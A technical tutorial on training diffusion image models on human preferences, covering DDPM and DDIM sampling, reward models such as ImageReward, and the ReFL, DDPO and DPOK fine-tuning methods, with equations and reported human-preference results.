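# From DDPO to ReFL, DRaFT and Diffusion-DPO: training diffusion image models on human preferences

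## Diffusion image models, preference data and the state of alignment in early 2023

A diffusion image model is a neural network that turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise over many small steps, usually to match a written prompt. Developers first train it on a very large set of captioned images, which teaches it to produce pictures that could have come from that set. Users also want the two dogs they asked for, hands with five fingers, and a picture they enjoy looking at. To better meet these demands, developers can add a second stage, training on human preferences. People compare generated images, and developers then change the model's weights so that it produces more of what people chose.

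*Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) traces the training of diffusion models on human preferences to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to human judgements and then train a language model to score well on it. Three approaches for image models appeared in 2023. In April, ReFL trained one denoising step on a reward model's gradient. In May, DDPO and DPOK treated denoising as reinforcement learning. In November, Diffusion-DPO removed the reward model and learned directly from people's comparisons of images. Liu and colleagues report that the makers of Stable Diffusion 3, a released product, have since applied Diffusion-DPO to their large base model.

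### Adding noise and taking it away

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the method the form that most later work builds on, known as DDPM. Take an image $x_0$, draw Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mix the two:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

The step number $t$ runs from 1 to $T$. As $t$ increases, $\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 towards 0 and $\sigma_t$ rises towards 1, with $\alpha_t^2 + \sigma_t^2 = 1$ at every step. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, and on their schedule $\alpha_T$ is about 0.006, so almost nothing of the image remains at the last step.

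Because the formula reaches any step in a single jump, training never has to run the whole chain. Each update picks an image and a random $t$, mixes in the noise, and trains a network $\epsilon_\theta$ to recover that noise:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $c$ is the prompt and $\theta$ is the network's weights. The loss comes from a bound on the likelihood of the training images, but Ho and colleagues dropped the bound's weighting factor for each step. Dropping it improved the Fréchet inception distance (a statistical distance between generated and real images, where lower is better) from 13.51 to 3.17 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, even though the likelihood bound got slightly worse.

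The network's noise prediction also gives an estimate of the finished image, since the mixing formula can be rearranged to $\hat{x}_0 = (x_t - \sigma_t \epsilon_\theta)/\alpha_t$. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* that this one-step estimate is blurry early in sampling because, under heavy noise, the network can do no better than predict the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one.

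Sampling starts from pure noise $x_T$ and repeats one update until $x_0$ remains:

$$x_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{\sigma_{t-1}^2 - s_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta + s_t z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

At each step, the sampler adds noise back to the predicted image, to a level slightly below the current one. Part of this noise is the noise that the network predicted, and part is fresh noise of size $s_t$. The original DDPM sampler uses a particular positive value of $s_t$ at each step. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) showed that the same trained network works with other values, including zero. With $s_t = 0$ the sampler (DDIM) is deterministic, so the same starting noise always gives the same picture. It can also skip most of the steps, and Song and colleagues obtained good samples 10 to 50 times faster than with DDPM. *Generative Diffusion Modeling*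 (Ding and Jin, 2024) describes both samplers with one parameter, $\eta$, which multiplies the fresh noise by anything from 0 (DDIM) to 1 (DDPM).

One run produces a sequence $x_T, \ldots, x_0$, called a denoising trajectory. Whether the trajectory contains fresh noise determines which training methods can use it.

### The missing likelihood

A language model gives a probability for each next word or word fragment, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole answer. RLHF needs that number, because the update makes well-scored answers more probable and badly scored ones less so. A diffusion model has no comparable number for a finished image. Many different trajectories could have ended in the same picture, and its probability is the integral over all of them:

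$$p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) = \int p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)\, dx_{1:T}$$

That integral can cover a thousand intermediate states, each with as many dimensions as the image, so nobody can compute it exactly. The bound behind the training loss gives a substitute. For the deterministic sampler, a formula tracks the change in density along the path, but Lai and colleagues judge it too computationally demanding to evaluate inside a training loop. In April 2023, Xu, Liu and colleagues argued in *ImageReward* that the RLHF method for language models does not carry over to diffusion models because the denoising process yields no likelihood for its images, a conclusion that seemed natural at the time.

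A single step is a different matter. Once $x_t$ is known, everything in the sampling update is fixed except the fresh noise $z$. The next state therefore follows a Gaussian distribution whose mean $\mu_\theta$ the network supplies and whose width is $s_t$, and its log-density is elementary:

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = -\frac{\lVert x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2}{2 s_t^2} + \text{const}$$

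The constant does not depend on the weights. Adding these terms over all steps, plus the fixed log-density of the starting noise, gives the exact log-probability of a trajectory. It can be computed from the stored intermediate states of a run, even though the probability of the final image is intractable. DDPO and DPOK rely on this. The calculation fails for DDIM, where $s_t = 0$, because the Gaussian shrinks to a point and the formula divides by zero.

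### Latents, guidance and LoRA

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) estimated that training the most powerful pixel-based diffusion models of the time would take 150 to 1,000 days on one V100 graphics processor. The paper reduces this computation by first training an autoencoder. The encoder compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and the decoder turns a latent back into an image. At a compression factor of 8, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid. The diffusion model adds and removes noise on latents instead of pixels, and the formulas above still hold with $x_0$ as the latent. Cross-attention layers let each region of the picture draw on the encoded words of the prompt. Stable Diffusion, the family of open models used in most of the 2023 experiments, works this way. Reward models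 usually score finished pixels, so a latent must be decoded before it can be scored, and a reward gradient must be backpropagated through the decoder.

Classifier-free guidance makes images follow their prompts more closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train one network both with and without conditioning information by deleting it at random from some training examples. At each sampling step the network then makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

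$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1 + w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$$

Raising $w$ improves individual images but makes them less varied as a set. Many implementations write the same rule with a scale of $1 + w$, so that 1 means no guidance; Xu and colleagues ran their comparisons at 7.5, the default. Even before alignment, guidance makes Stable Diffusion's images match the prompt more closely and vary less, and a preference method has to improve on that baseline.

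*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reduces the memory needed to fine-tune a large model. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$. If $W_0$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and the product has rank 4, training adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of a million. $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. On the language model GPT-3, LoRA cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, mostly because the optimiser stores no state for frozen weights. Training must still store activations, the intermediate results used in the backward pass, and these become the bottleneck when differentiating through a long sampling chain. Many preference-training methods compare the model against a frozen copy of the original. With LoRA, subtracting $BA$ recovers the original, so a second copy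 need not be kept in memory.

### From comparisons to an objective

People find it hard to give an image a mark out of ten and to use the scale consistently. Choosing between two images is easier, and the usual record is a preference pair: one prompt $c$, a winner $x^w$ and a loser $x^l$. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, links such choices to a hidden score $r$. It sets the probability that a person prefers the winner to

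$$p(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \text{sigmoid}\big(r(c, x^w) - r(c, x^l)\big), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

Two images with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, while a lead of one point gives the higher-scored image a 73% chance and a lead of two points 88%. To train a reward model, developers minimise the negative logarithm of the recorded winner's probability over all pairs. This pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down until the predicted win rates match the observed ones. Because the probability depends only on the difference between scores, adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes nothing. Comparisons within a prompt can therefore rank two dog pictures against each other, but not a dog picture against a picture of a castle.

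A reward model alone is a dangerous target. It has seen a limited range of images, and a generator that pursues its score without restraint can find pictures that score highly for bad reasons. This is over-optimisation, also called reward hacking. The standard objective therefore charges the trained model $p_\theta$ for moving away from a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the frozen pretrained model:

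$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{c,\; x \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\big[r(c, x)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\,\Vert\, p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid c)\big)\Big]$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price. The problem has an exact solution for each prompt:

$$p^*(x \mid c) = p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\,\frac{e^{\,r(c,\, x)/\beta}}{Z(c)}$$

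with $Z(c)$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes one line. Substituting $p^*$ into the objective turns it, for each prompt, into $\beta \log Z(c) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \Vert p^*)$; the first term does not depend on $\theta$, and the second is best when $p_\theta$ equals $p^*$.

So the ideal aligned model is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted. Suppose two images are equally likely under the reference model and one has a reward one point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal model produces the higher-reward image 2.7 times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1. Lai and colleagues describe the same tradeoff, in which a small $\beta$ gives higher reward but less variety and more risk of reward hacking, while a large $\beta$ keeps the model safe and nearly unchanged. If the reference model could never produce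 an image, neither can the aligned model, whatever the value of $\beta$. Guidance has a similar form, since Ho and Salimans motivate it as multiplying the model's density by $p(c \mid x)^w$, which is the formula above with $\log p(c \mid x)$ as the reward and $\beta = 1/w$.

We know the optimum but still need a way to sample images from it. $Z(c)$ is a sum over every possible image, and the KL term contains the intractable likelihood of finished images. The methods of 2023 differ largely in how they handle these two problems, or in whether they omit the KL term.

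### The scorers and their data

Four reward models recur in the experiments. The simplest, the LAION aesthetic predictor, estimates how attractive a picture is without looking at the prompt, so training on it alone does not reward a model for drawing what the user asked for. It builds on CLIP, a network that places images and texts in a common space, with matching ones close together. ImageReward, HPSv2 (Human Preference Score v2) and PickScore all take the prompt into account and were trained on human choices. Kirstain and colleagues released PickScore with Pick-a-Pic, an open dataset they collected in 2023 from people who generated images online and clicked on the one they preferred. Pick-a-Pic later became the main training set for Diffusion-DPO. Xu and colleagues objected that online clicks are noisy and follow no common standard, so they hired and trained annotators instead.

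The ImageReward team selected 10,000 varied prompts by real users from DiffusionDB, a public collection, each with four to nine generated images. Annotators rated every image for match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the images for each prompt from best to worst. Inspectors checked the work and sent invalid annotations back. After two months the team had valid rankings for 8,878 prompts, which yielded 136,892 compared pairs. The reward model consists of BLIP, a pretrained image-and-text network, and a small added network that outputs one number. It was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The model overfitted quickly, and the team got its best result by freezing 70% of BLIP's transformer layers.

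On 466 held-out prompts, ImageReward picked the same image as the human annotator in 65.1% of pairs, where chance is 50%. CLIP similarity scores reached 54.8%, the LAION aesthetic predictor 57.4%, and BLIP without the extra training 57.8%. Annotators agreed with one another 65.3% of the time, but this was measured on 40 other prompts. Human agreement on the 466 test prompts may well be higher, because they came from annotators whose choices were closer to the researchers' own. It is fairer to compare the model and the annotators on the same 40 prompts, where the model agreed with annotators 65.3% of the time, as often as they agreed with one another. The researchers agreed with each other 71.2% of the time on those prompts.

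ImageReward is thus about as reliable as one trained annotator, and two trained annotators disagree on a third of the pairs. Increasing the number of training prompts from 1,000 to 8,000 raised its accuracy only from 63.1% to 65.1%. Averages over many images are more reliable than individual scores. When the researchers ranked six image generators by hand on 100 prompts, the average ImageReward scores gave the same ranking, while the average CLIP scores did not. However, a training algorithm optimizes the score of each image it generates, so errors in individual scores affect training.

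### Weighting and filtering

The first attempts to use such scores kept the diffusion loss and changed the images that went into it. Lee, Liu and colleagues published theirs, *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, in February 2023. They wrote prompts that combine simple elements such as a number, a colour and a setting ("two green dogs in a city"), generated up to 60 images for each with Stable Diffusion v1.5, and asked several people to label each image good or bad. They trained a reward model to predict these labels, then fine-tuned the generator on log-likelihood weighted by reward. In practice, for a diffusion model, this means multiplying each image's denoising loss by its reward.

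RAFT, which Dong and colleagues proposed that April, filters images instead. The diffusion model generates a batch of images, the reward model ranks them, and the diffusion model trains on the best ones as ordinary training data. The cycle then repeats. A third variant, dataset filtering, also keeps the disliked images but labels them as weird, so that the model learns to distinguish them from the preferred ones.

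All of this is easy to build because it needs no image likelihood, no differentiable reward and no code beyond the ordinary training loop. Weighting is also sound in principle. If developers sample from the reference model and weight each image by $\exp(r/\beta)$, the fitted model with unlimited samples is exactly the closed-form optimum $p^*$. Lee and colleagues, however, used the reward itself, a number between 0 and 1, as the weight. An image scoring 0.9 then counts only three times as much as one scoring 0.3, and the model still learns to imitate both.

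Xu and colleagues tested the three approaches on Stable Diffusion v1.4. Each method used ImageReward as the reward model and 20,000 training samples, and people judged the results. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the fine-tuned model to the original, so a figure below 50% means that training made the model worse.

| Method | 466 prompts by real users | 90 benchmark prompts |
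|---|---|---|
| Dataset filtering | 55.2% | 51.7% |
| Reward weighting | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| RAFT, first round | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| RAFT, second round | 30.9% | 33.0% |
| RAFT, third round | 21.0% | 26.2% |

Only dataset filtering helped, and not by much. RAFT's decline is an early case of over-optimisation. Each round trained on the images that ImageReward had ranked highest, but people liked the results less and less. These comparisons call for some caution because Xu and colleagues were presenting a rival method, ReFL, and ran their own versions of the others. Both reward weighting and RAFT had worked in their inventors' experiments. Xu and colleagues attributed the difference to their test prompts, which came from real users and were more varied and complex than Lee and colleagues' templates.

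They called such approaches "virtually indirect", which fits because the score decides only which images the model imitates and how strongly. Since the weights never fall below zero, even a bad image still pulls the model slightly towards itself, and no image in the training set is better than the best one the generator happened to produce. The reward model is a neural network, so it can also supply the derivative of the score with respect to the image, which shows how each pixel would have to change for the score to rise. Neither weighting nor filtering uses this derivative.

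## April 2023: ReFL trains one denoising step on a reward model's gradient

Reward feedback learning, or ReFL, fine-tunes a diffusion model using the reward model's gradient, which weighting and filtering methods do not use. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the reward model through the decoder to the denoising network's weights. ReFL does not need an image's likelihood. Xu and colleagues had ruled out copying RLHF from language models because that likelihood was unavailable.

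ReFL is usually dated to April 2023, when the ImageReward paper appeared, but the first version of that paper presented only the reward model and left fine-tuning to future work. The ReFL training script is dated 1 May 2023, and a revision of the paper describes the method. ReFL therefore dates from about the same time as DDPO, which appeared that month in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

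### Scoring an unfinished image

A 40-step sampling run calls the denoising network 40 times. Differentiating the final score through the whole run would require storing or recomputing the activations of all 40 calls. To avoid this, the team tested whether the reward model could judge an image before it was finished. At each step, they took the one-step estimate $\hat{x}_0$ of the clean image and scored it with ImageReward.

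Before about step 15, the scores were low for every image and were a poor guide to how the picture would turn out. Between steps 15 and 30, the better images began to stand out, and after step 30 the scores separated good generations from bad ones. ReFL therefore trains only on the last ten steps.

The formula for the estimate, $\hat{x}_0 = (x_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta)/\alpha_t$, which Ding and Jin call Tweedie's formula, helps to explain the pattern.

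Suppose one number in the latent has a clean value of 0.5 and the noise mixed into it was 1.0. The network estimates the noise at 0.9, which is 10% too low.

- Late in sampling, with $\alpha_t = 0.96$ and $\sigma_t = 0.28$, the noisy value is $0.96 \times 0.5 + 0.28 \times 1.0 = 0.76$. The estimate is $(0.76 - 0.28 \times 0.9)/0.96 = 0.529$, close to the true 0.5.
- Early in sampling, with $\alpha_t = 0.28$ and $\sigma_t = 0.96$, the noisy value is $0.28 \times 0.5 + 0.96 \times 1.0 = 1.10$. The estimate is $(1.10 - 0.96 \times 0.9)/0.28 = 0.843$.

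The same error in the predicted noise causes about twelve times more error in the estimated image in the early case, because the formula multiplies it by $\sigma_t/\alpha_t$. The gap is smaller in practice, since a network predicts noise more accurately when its input is almost all noise. Even so, early estimates are blurry, unlike the finished pictures ImageReward was trained on.

### One training update

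ReFL needs only a prompt for its reward update, because the model generates the image itself. This makes the method on-policy, meaning it always trains on what the current version of the model produces.

1. Draw pure noise and choose one of the last ten denoising steps at random.
2. Run the sampler up to that step without storing anything for a backward pass.
3. Run the denoising network once more, this time storing its activations, and compute $\hat{x}_0$ from its prediction.
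4. Decode $\hat{x}_0$ into an image, shrink the image to the 224 by 224 pixels that the reward model takes, and score it against the prompt.
5. Turn the score into a loss, backpropagate it, and update the denoising network. The text encoder, the decoder and the reward model stay frozen.

The paper's algorithm alternates these updates with ordinary pretraining updates on real captioned images. The pretraining loss is meant to preserve the model's ability to generate images while the other updates train it for a higher reward score.

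Some descriptions of ReFL give the range of trained steps as 30 to 40, while the algorithm has $[T_1, T_2] = [1, 10]$. Both refer to the same ten steps. The first counts the steps the sampler has already taken, and the second uses the index $t$, which counts down from 40 at pure noise. In the script, the sampler completes between 30 and 39 steps before the trained one, which corresponds to $t = 10$ through $t = 1$. *ImageReFL* (2025) gives the range as $[0, 10]$ for a 40-step schedule, which differs only in where the count ends.

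The team chose the step at random because, in their trials, training on the last step alone was unstable and gave poor results. The DRaFT paper tested last-step training again that September.

For the map from score to loss, the paper specifies a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The script fills in the details:

$$L_{\text{reward}} = \lambda \cdot \max\big(0,\; 2 - r(c, \hat{x}_0)\big), \qquad \lambda = 10^{-3}$$

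ImageReward's scores have a mean of about 0 and a variance of about 1, so 2 is an exceptionally good score. ReFL pushes the model towards a higher score only on images that score below 2, because the loss and its gradient are both zero above that. Few images reach this cap. Stable Diffusion v1.4 averaged 0.11 on the test prompts before training and 0.61 after. Some later versions of ReFL drop the cap. *Hyper-SD* (2024), which uses ReFL to improve a model that generates images in very few steps, takes the negative score as the loss.

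The weight $\lambda$ keeps the reward loss small relative to the pretraining loss. It matters less in the released script, which omits the pretraining updates and so has only the reward loss. The script uses AdamW, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so multiplying every gradient by the same constant hardly changes the updates. Anyone using the script unmodified has to rely mainly on the cap and on stopping early. By default, the script runs 100 updates at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$.

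For a score below 2, the gradient that reaches the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{reward}} = \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_t}{\alpha_t}\left(\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial r}{\partial \hat{x}_0}$$

The last factor is the reward gradient, carried back through the decoder to the latent. In the late example above, suppose the score rises by 2 for each unit increase in the latent number. If the network lowers its noise prediction by 0.1, the estimate rises by $0.1 \times 0.28/0.96 = 0.029$ and the score by 0.058. Gradient descent therefore pushes the prediction down. The ratio $\sigma_t/\alpha_t$ shrinks towards zero at the end of sampling, so by the last step the network's prediction can alter only the finest detail.

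The formula treats $x_t$ as a constant, even though the same network produced it over the preceding steps. This saves memory because the backward pass goes through the denoising network once instead of 40 times, although, as *FewStepRL* (2026) points out, it must also go through the decoder and the reward model. ReFL saves much less computation than memory because it still runs an average of 34.5 sampling steps without a gradient to obtain one step with a gradient, whereas an ordinary pretraining update calls the network once.

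The script also samples without classifier-free guidance, which people normally use with Stable Diffusion. At the default scale of 7.5, guidance multiplies a change in the prompted prediction by 7.5 and subtracts 6.5 times any change in the unprompted one. Training can therefore change the images users see by a different amount than the images ReFL trained on.

### What people preferred

The team compared ReFL with the weighting and filtering methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4. They trained in half precision on eight 40 GB A100 GPUs. Every method used the same learning rate, and those that needed pretraining images used the same subset of LAION's aesthetic collection. Annotators then ranked the models' images for each prompt. The 90 benchmark prompts were harder than the 466 from real users and covered several kinds of task.

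On the real-user prompts, people preferred the ReFL model to the original in 58.8% of comparisons. The best of the other methods, dataset filtering, reached 55.2%. If each prompt supplied one comparison, the standard error on ReFL's figure would be about 2.3 percentage points. ReFL's lead over the original model would then be far too large to be due to chance, but its 3.6-point lead over dataset filtering could be due to chance. In direct comparisons between the fine-tuned models, ReFL had the highest win rate against each of the others.

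The way the team had to adapt reward weighting may have contributed to its making the model worse. ImageReward's scores are often negative, so the team rescaled them to run from 0 for the worst image in the sample to 1 for the best. A middling image then keeps a weight near the middle of the range. ReFL needs no such rescaling because it uses the score's gradient rather than its value.

In a second evaluation, the team tested ReFL with three reward models, including HPS, the first version of the Human Preference Score. For each reward model, they also tried the simpler method of generating 64 images with the original model and keeping the one with the highest score. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won against ordinary output from the original model.

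| Reward model | ReFL, real-user prompts | ReFL, benchmark prompts | Best of 64, real-user prompts | Best of 64, benchmark prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 52.9% | 52.9% | 67.2% | 69.2% |
| PickScore | 56.9% | 55.1% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
| ImageReward | 58.4% | 58.7% | 73.3% | 74.4% |

Xu and colleagues quote the 58.4% as ReFL's main result in their code repository. ImageReward came first in every column, though the test may have favoured it if the judges used the same written criteria as the annotators who supplied its training data.

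Picking the best of 64 images beat ReFL by a wide margin with all three reward models. On the real-user prompts, it raised the average ImageReward score from 0.11 to 1.34, while ReFL achieved only about two fifths of that gain. So the original model could already produce much better pictures than it usually did, and ReFL made them only somewhat more common. But selection takes 64 times as much sampling for every picture a user requests, while ReFL requires extra computation only during training.

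Small differences in ImageReward scores are a poor guide to which model people prefer. On the benchmark prompts, the model trained with PickScore had a slightly higher average ImageReward score than the model trained with ImageReward, 0.491 against 0.482. But people chose the ImageReward-trained model over the original 58.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the PickScore-trained model.

### The cost of the shortcut

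ReFL works only with a reward that has a derivative. ImageReward, PickScore and the LAION aesthetic predictor qualify because they are neural networks. Computing the derivative requires their weights, so a remote service that returns only a score is not enough. A person's click and the size of a compressed image file have no derivative, but DDPO can use them because it needs only the reward's value.

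ReFL also scores an estimate of the final image, made as many as ten steps before the end, rather than the finished image a user would receive. The remaining steps would normally sharpen and correct this estimate, so a model could learn to make estimates that score well without improving its finished images by as much. Human judges saw finished images and still preferred ReFL's, which suggests that this was not a serious problem at Stable Diffusion's scale and with brief training.

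Training a single late step also limits what ReFL can easily change. The scores become informative after step 30 because much of the picture is settled by then, and the gradient can't easily change what is already settled. If the prompt asks for two dogs and the half-finished picture contains three, a late step can improve the fur far more easily than it can remove a dog. The network uses the same weights at every step, so some of what it learns may carry over to the early steps, but ReFL gives those steps no direct training signal.

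ReFL also doesn't solve the standard objective with its KL penalty. The pretraining loss pulls the model towards a collection of real captioned images rather than towards the reference model, and there is no formula for the distribution that ReFL should produce. In the revised paper, Xu and colleagues wrote that ReFL "remains an approximation of original RLHF algorithms", and they called for unbiased methods with firmer theory. Later in 2023, *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, the paper that introduced DRaFT, treated ReFL as a special case of a more general algorithm.

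The single-step design has lasted because image models have grown and memory is still scarce. *CRAFT* (2026) uses it to teach a large diffusion transformer to reproduce particular subjects from reference pictures, and recommends single-step methods for models of that kind because they need little memory and train stably. It trains LoRA weights instead of the whole network, and it adapts the estimate for flow-matching models, which predict a velocity $f_\theta$ in place of the noise:

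$$\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\, f_\theta(x_t, t)$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise. The estimate multiplies any error in the predicted velocity by $t$, so it doesn't magnify the error as dividing by a small $\alpha_t$ did early in the worked example. Early estimates are still blurry, however.

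## May 2023: DDPO and DPOK treat denoising as reinforcement learning

In May 2023, two groups independently trained Stable Diffusion by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to high rewards. One group called its method DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization). Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) presented the other method in *DPOK*, which adds a KL penalty to keep the model close to its pretrained version.

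Unlike ReFL, both methods use only the reward's value, not its gradient. A single number carries much less information than a gradient about how to improve an image, and in the 2023 experiments the model had to generate tens of thousands of images to learn from it.

### Denoising as a series of actions

DDPO and DPOK use the exact log-probability of the denoising trajectory in place of the finished image's likelihood, which is unavailable. Both papers describe sampling as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning.

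| Term | Meaning in denoising |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt $c$, the step number $t$ and the current noisy latent $x_t$ |
| Action | The next latent, $x_{t-1}$ |
| Policy | The Gaussian $p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$, from which the sampler draws the action |
| Transition | The action becomes the next state, with no further randomness |
| Reward | $r(c, x_0)$ after the last step and zero before it |

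A 50-step run therefore consists of 50 actions followed by one reward. The sampler has to add fresh noise at each step, because deterministic DDIM sampling would allow only one action in each state.

Earlier in 2023, Ying Fan and Kangwook Lee, who both worked on DPOK, had already used a policy gradient to make a diffusion model produce realistic pictures in few steps. Their reward came from a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, and they worked with small images such as those in CIFAR-10. DDPO and DPOK applied the same kind of update to a large text-to-image model.

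### The policy gradient

The aim is to raise the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r(c, x_0)]$. For a fixed prompt, this is an integral over all trajectories, each weighted by its probability. The weights $\theta$ affect only the probabilities, so differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \int r(c, x_0)\, \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)\, dx_{0:T} = \int r(c, x_0)\, p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)\, dx_{0:T}$$

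The second form uses the identity $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$. It is an average over trajectories again, so the model can estimate it by generating images. Only the per-step terms of the trajectory's log-probability depend on $\theta$, which leaves

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(c, x_0) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) \right]$$

This is REINFORCE, the oldest common policy-gradient estimator. Fan and colleagues prove that it holds for diffusion models if the trajectory's probability times its reward, and the gradient of that product, change continuously with the weights. The estimator uses the reward only as a multiplier, so the reward can come from any source that returns a number.

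For a Gaussian step, the gradient has a simple form:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \left(\frac{\partial \mu_\theta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta}{s_t^2}$$

The difference $x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta$ is the fresh noise the sampler added. If the finished image earns a positive reward, the update moves the predicted mean towards $x_{t-1}$, and if the reward is negative, it moves the mean away. All 50 noise draws share the same reward, including those that made no difference to the picture, so the estimate from any one image is very noisy. The useful changes add up and the accidental ones cancel out only over many images.

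This estimator needs little memory. Training treats the stored latents $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$ as constants, so each term of the sum depends on the denoising network at only one step. The backward pass can therefore run one step at a time, adding each result to a running total and freeing the activations before the next step. Fan and colleagues considered differentiating the reward through the whole trajectory instead, but rejected this because, over so many steps, it uses memory inefficiently and may be numerically unstable, which would make it hard to scale to high-resolution images. DRaFT and AlignProp used that approach a few months later, with ways of reducing memory use.

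### Reusing a batch of images

REINFORCE is strictly on-policy. Once an update has changed the weights, the images in hand come from an older version of the model, and the formula no longer applies to them. Generating a new batch after every update is expensive, so both groups also use importance sampling, which corrects each step for the change in its probability:

$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}$$

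Here $p_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the images. The gradient becomes an average over old trajectories, with each step's term multiplied by $\rho_t$. An exact correction would need the product of the ratios over the whole trajectory, so weighting each step by its own ratio is accurate only while the new model is close to the old one.

To keep the models close, both groups borrow clipping from PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. DDPO minimises

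$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\big(\rho_t A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)\right]$$

where $A$ is the reward after normalisation, positive for a better-than-average image and negative for a worse one. If the image was good, a step stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds $1+\varepsilon$. If the image was bad, the step stops contributing once its ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon$.

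Suppose the sampler drew $x_{t-1} = 1.0$ for one number in the latent, when the mean was 0.80 and the width $s_t$ was 0.1. An update then moved the mean to 0.81.

- Under the old model, the log-density is $-(1.0 - 0.80)^2 / (2 \times 0.01) = -2.000$, leaving out a constant that both models share.
- Under the new model, it is $-(1.0 - 0.81)^2 / (2 \times 0.01) = -1.805$.
- The log-ratio is 0.195, and the ratio is $e^{0.195}$, or about 1.22.

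So moving the mean by a tenth of the noise width made this draw 22% more likely. A latent in Stable Diffusion contains $4 \times 64 \times 64 = 16{,}384$ such numbers. Calculating the exact ratio for the whole latent requires adding their log-ratios, so even small changes in the weights can make it enormous or tiny.

Both groups set $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001, whereas 0.2 is common elsewhere in reinforcement learning. The DDPO team remarked on how small it had to be, and the released code suggests a reason. In *modeling_sd_base.py*, a file in Hugging Face's TRL library derived from Kevin Black's PyTorch version of DDPO, Black and metric-space (2023) compute the log-density of each of the latent's 16,384 numbers and then take the mean instead of the sum. The code therefore clips the 16,384th root of the true ratio.

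On that scale, 0.0001 is much less strict than it looks. It allows a total log-ratio of about $16{,}384 \times 0.0001 = 1.64$, so a whole denoising step can become about five times as likely, or about a fifth as likely, before the clip takes effect. In the worked example, if no other number in the latent had changed, the averaged ratio would be only 1.000012, well inside the range. Summing the log-densities while keeping the published $\varepsilon$ would clip almost every step as soon as the weights moved. The same file sets $\eta = 0$ by default, which makes the sampler deterministic, so training needs a higher value.

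### The DDPO recipe

The DDPO team started from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and trained only the denoising network, keeping the text encoder and the autoencoder frozen. One iteration goes as follows.

1. Generate 256 images with 50 denoising steps each, storing all the intermediate latents and their log-probabilities.
2. Score the finished images.
3. Normalise each score using the running mean and standard deviation of the scores for the same prompt.
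4. Split the images into four batches of 64 and make one update on each, adding up the gradient over all 50 steps of every image.
5. Throw the images away and start again with the updated model.

A simpler variant omits importance sampling and makes a single update on all 256 images. It performed slightly worse, which the team attributed to making fewer updates.

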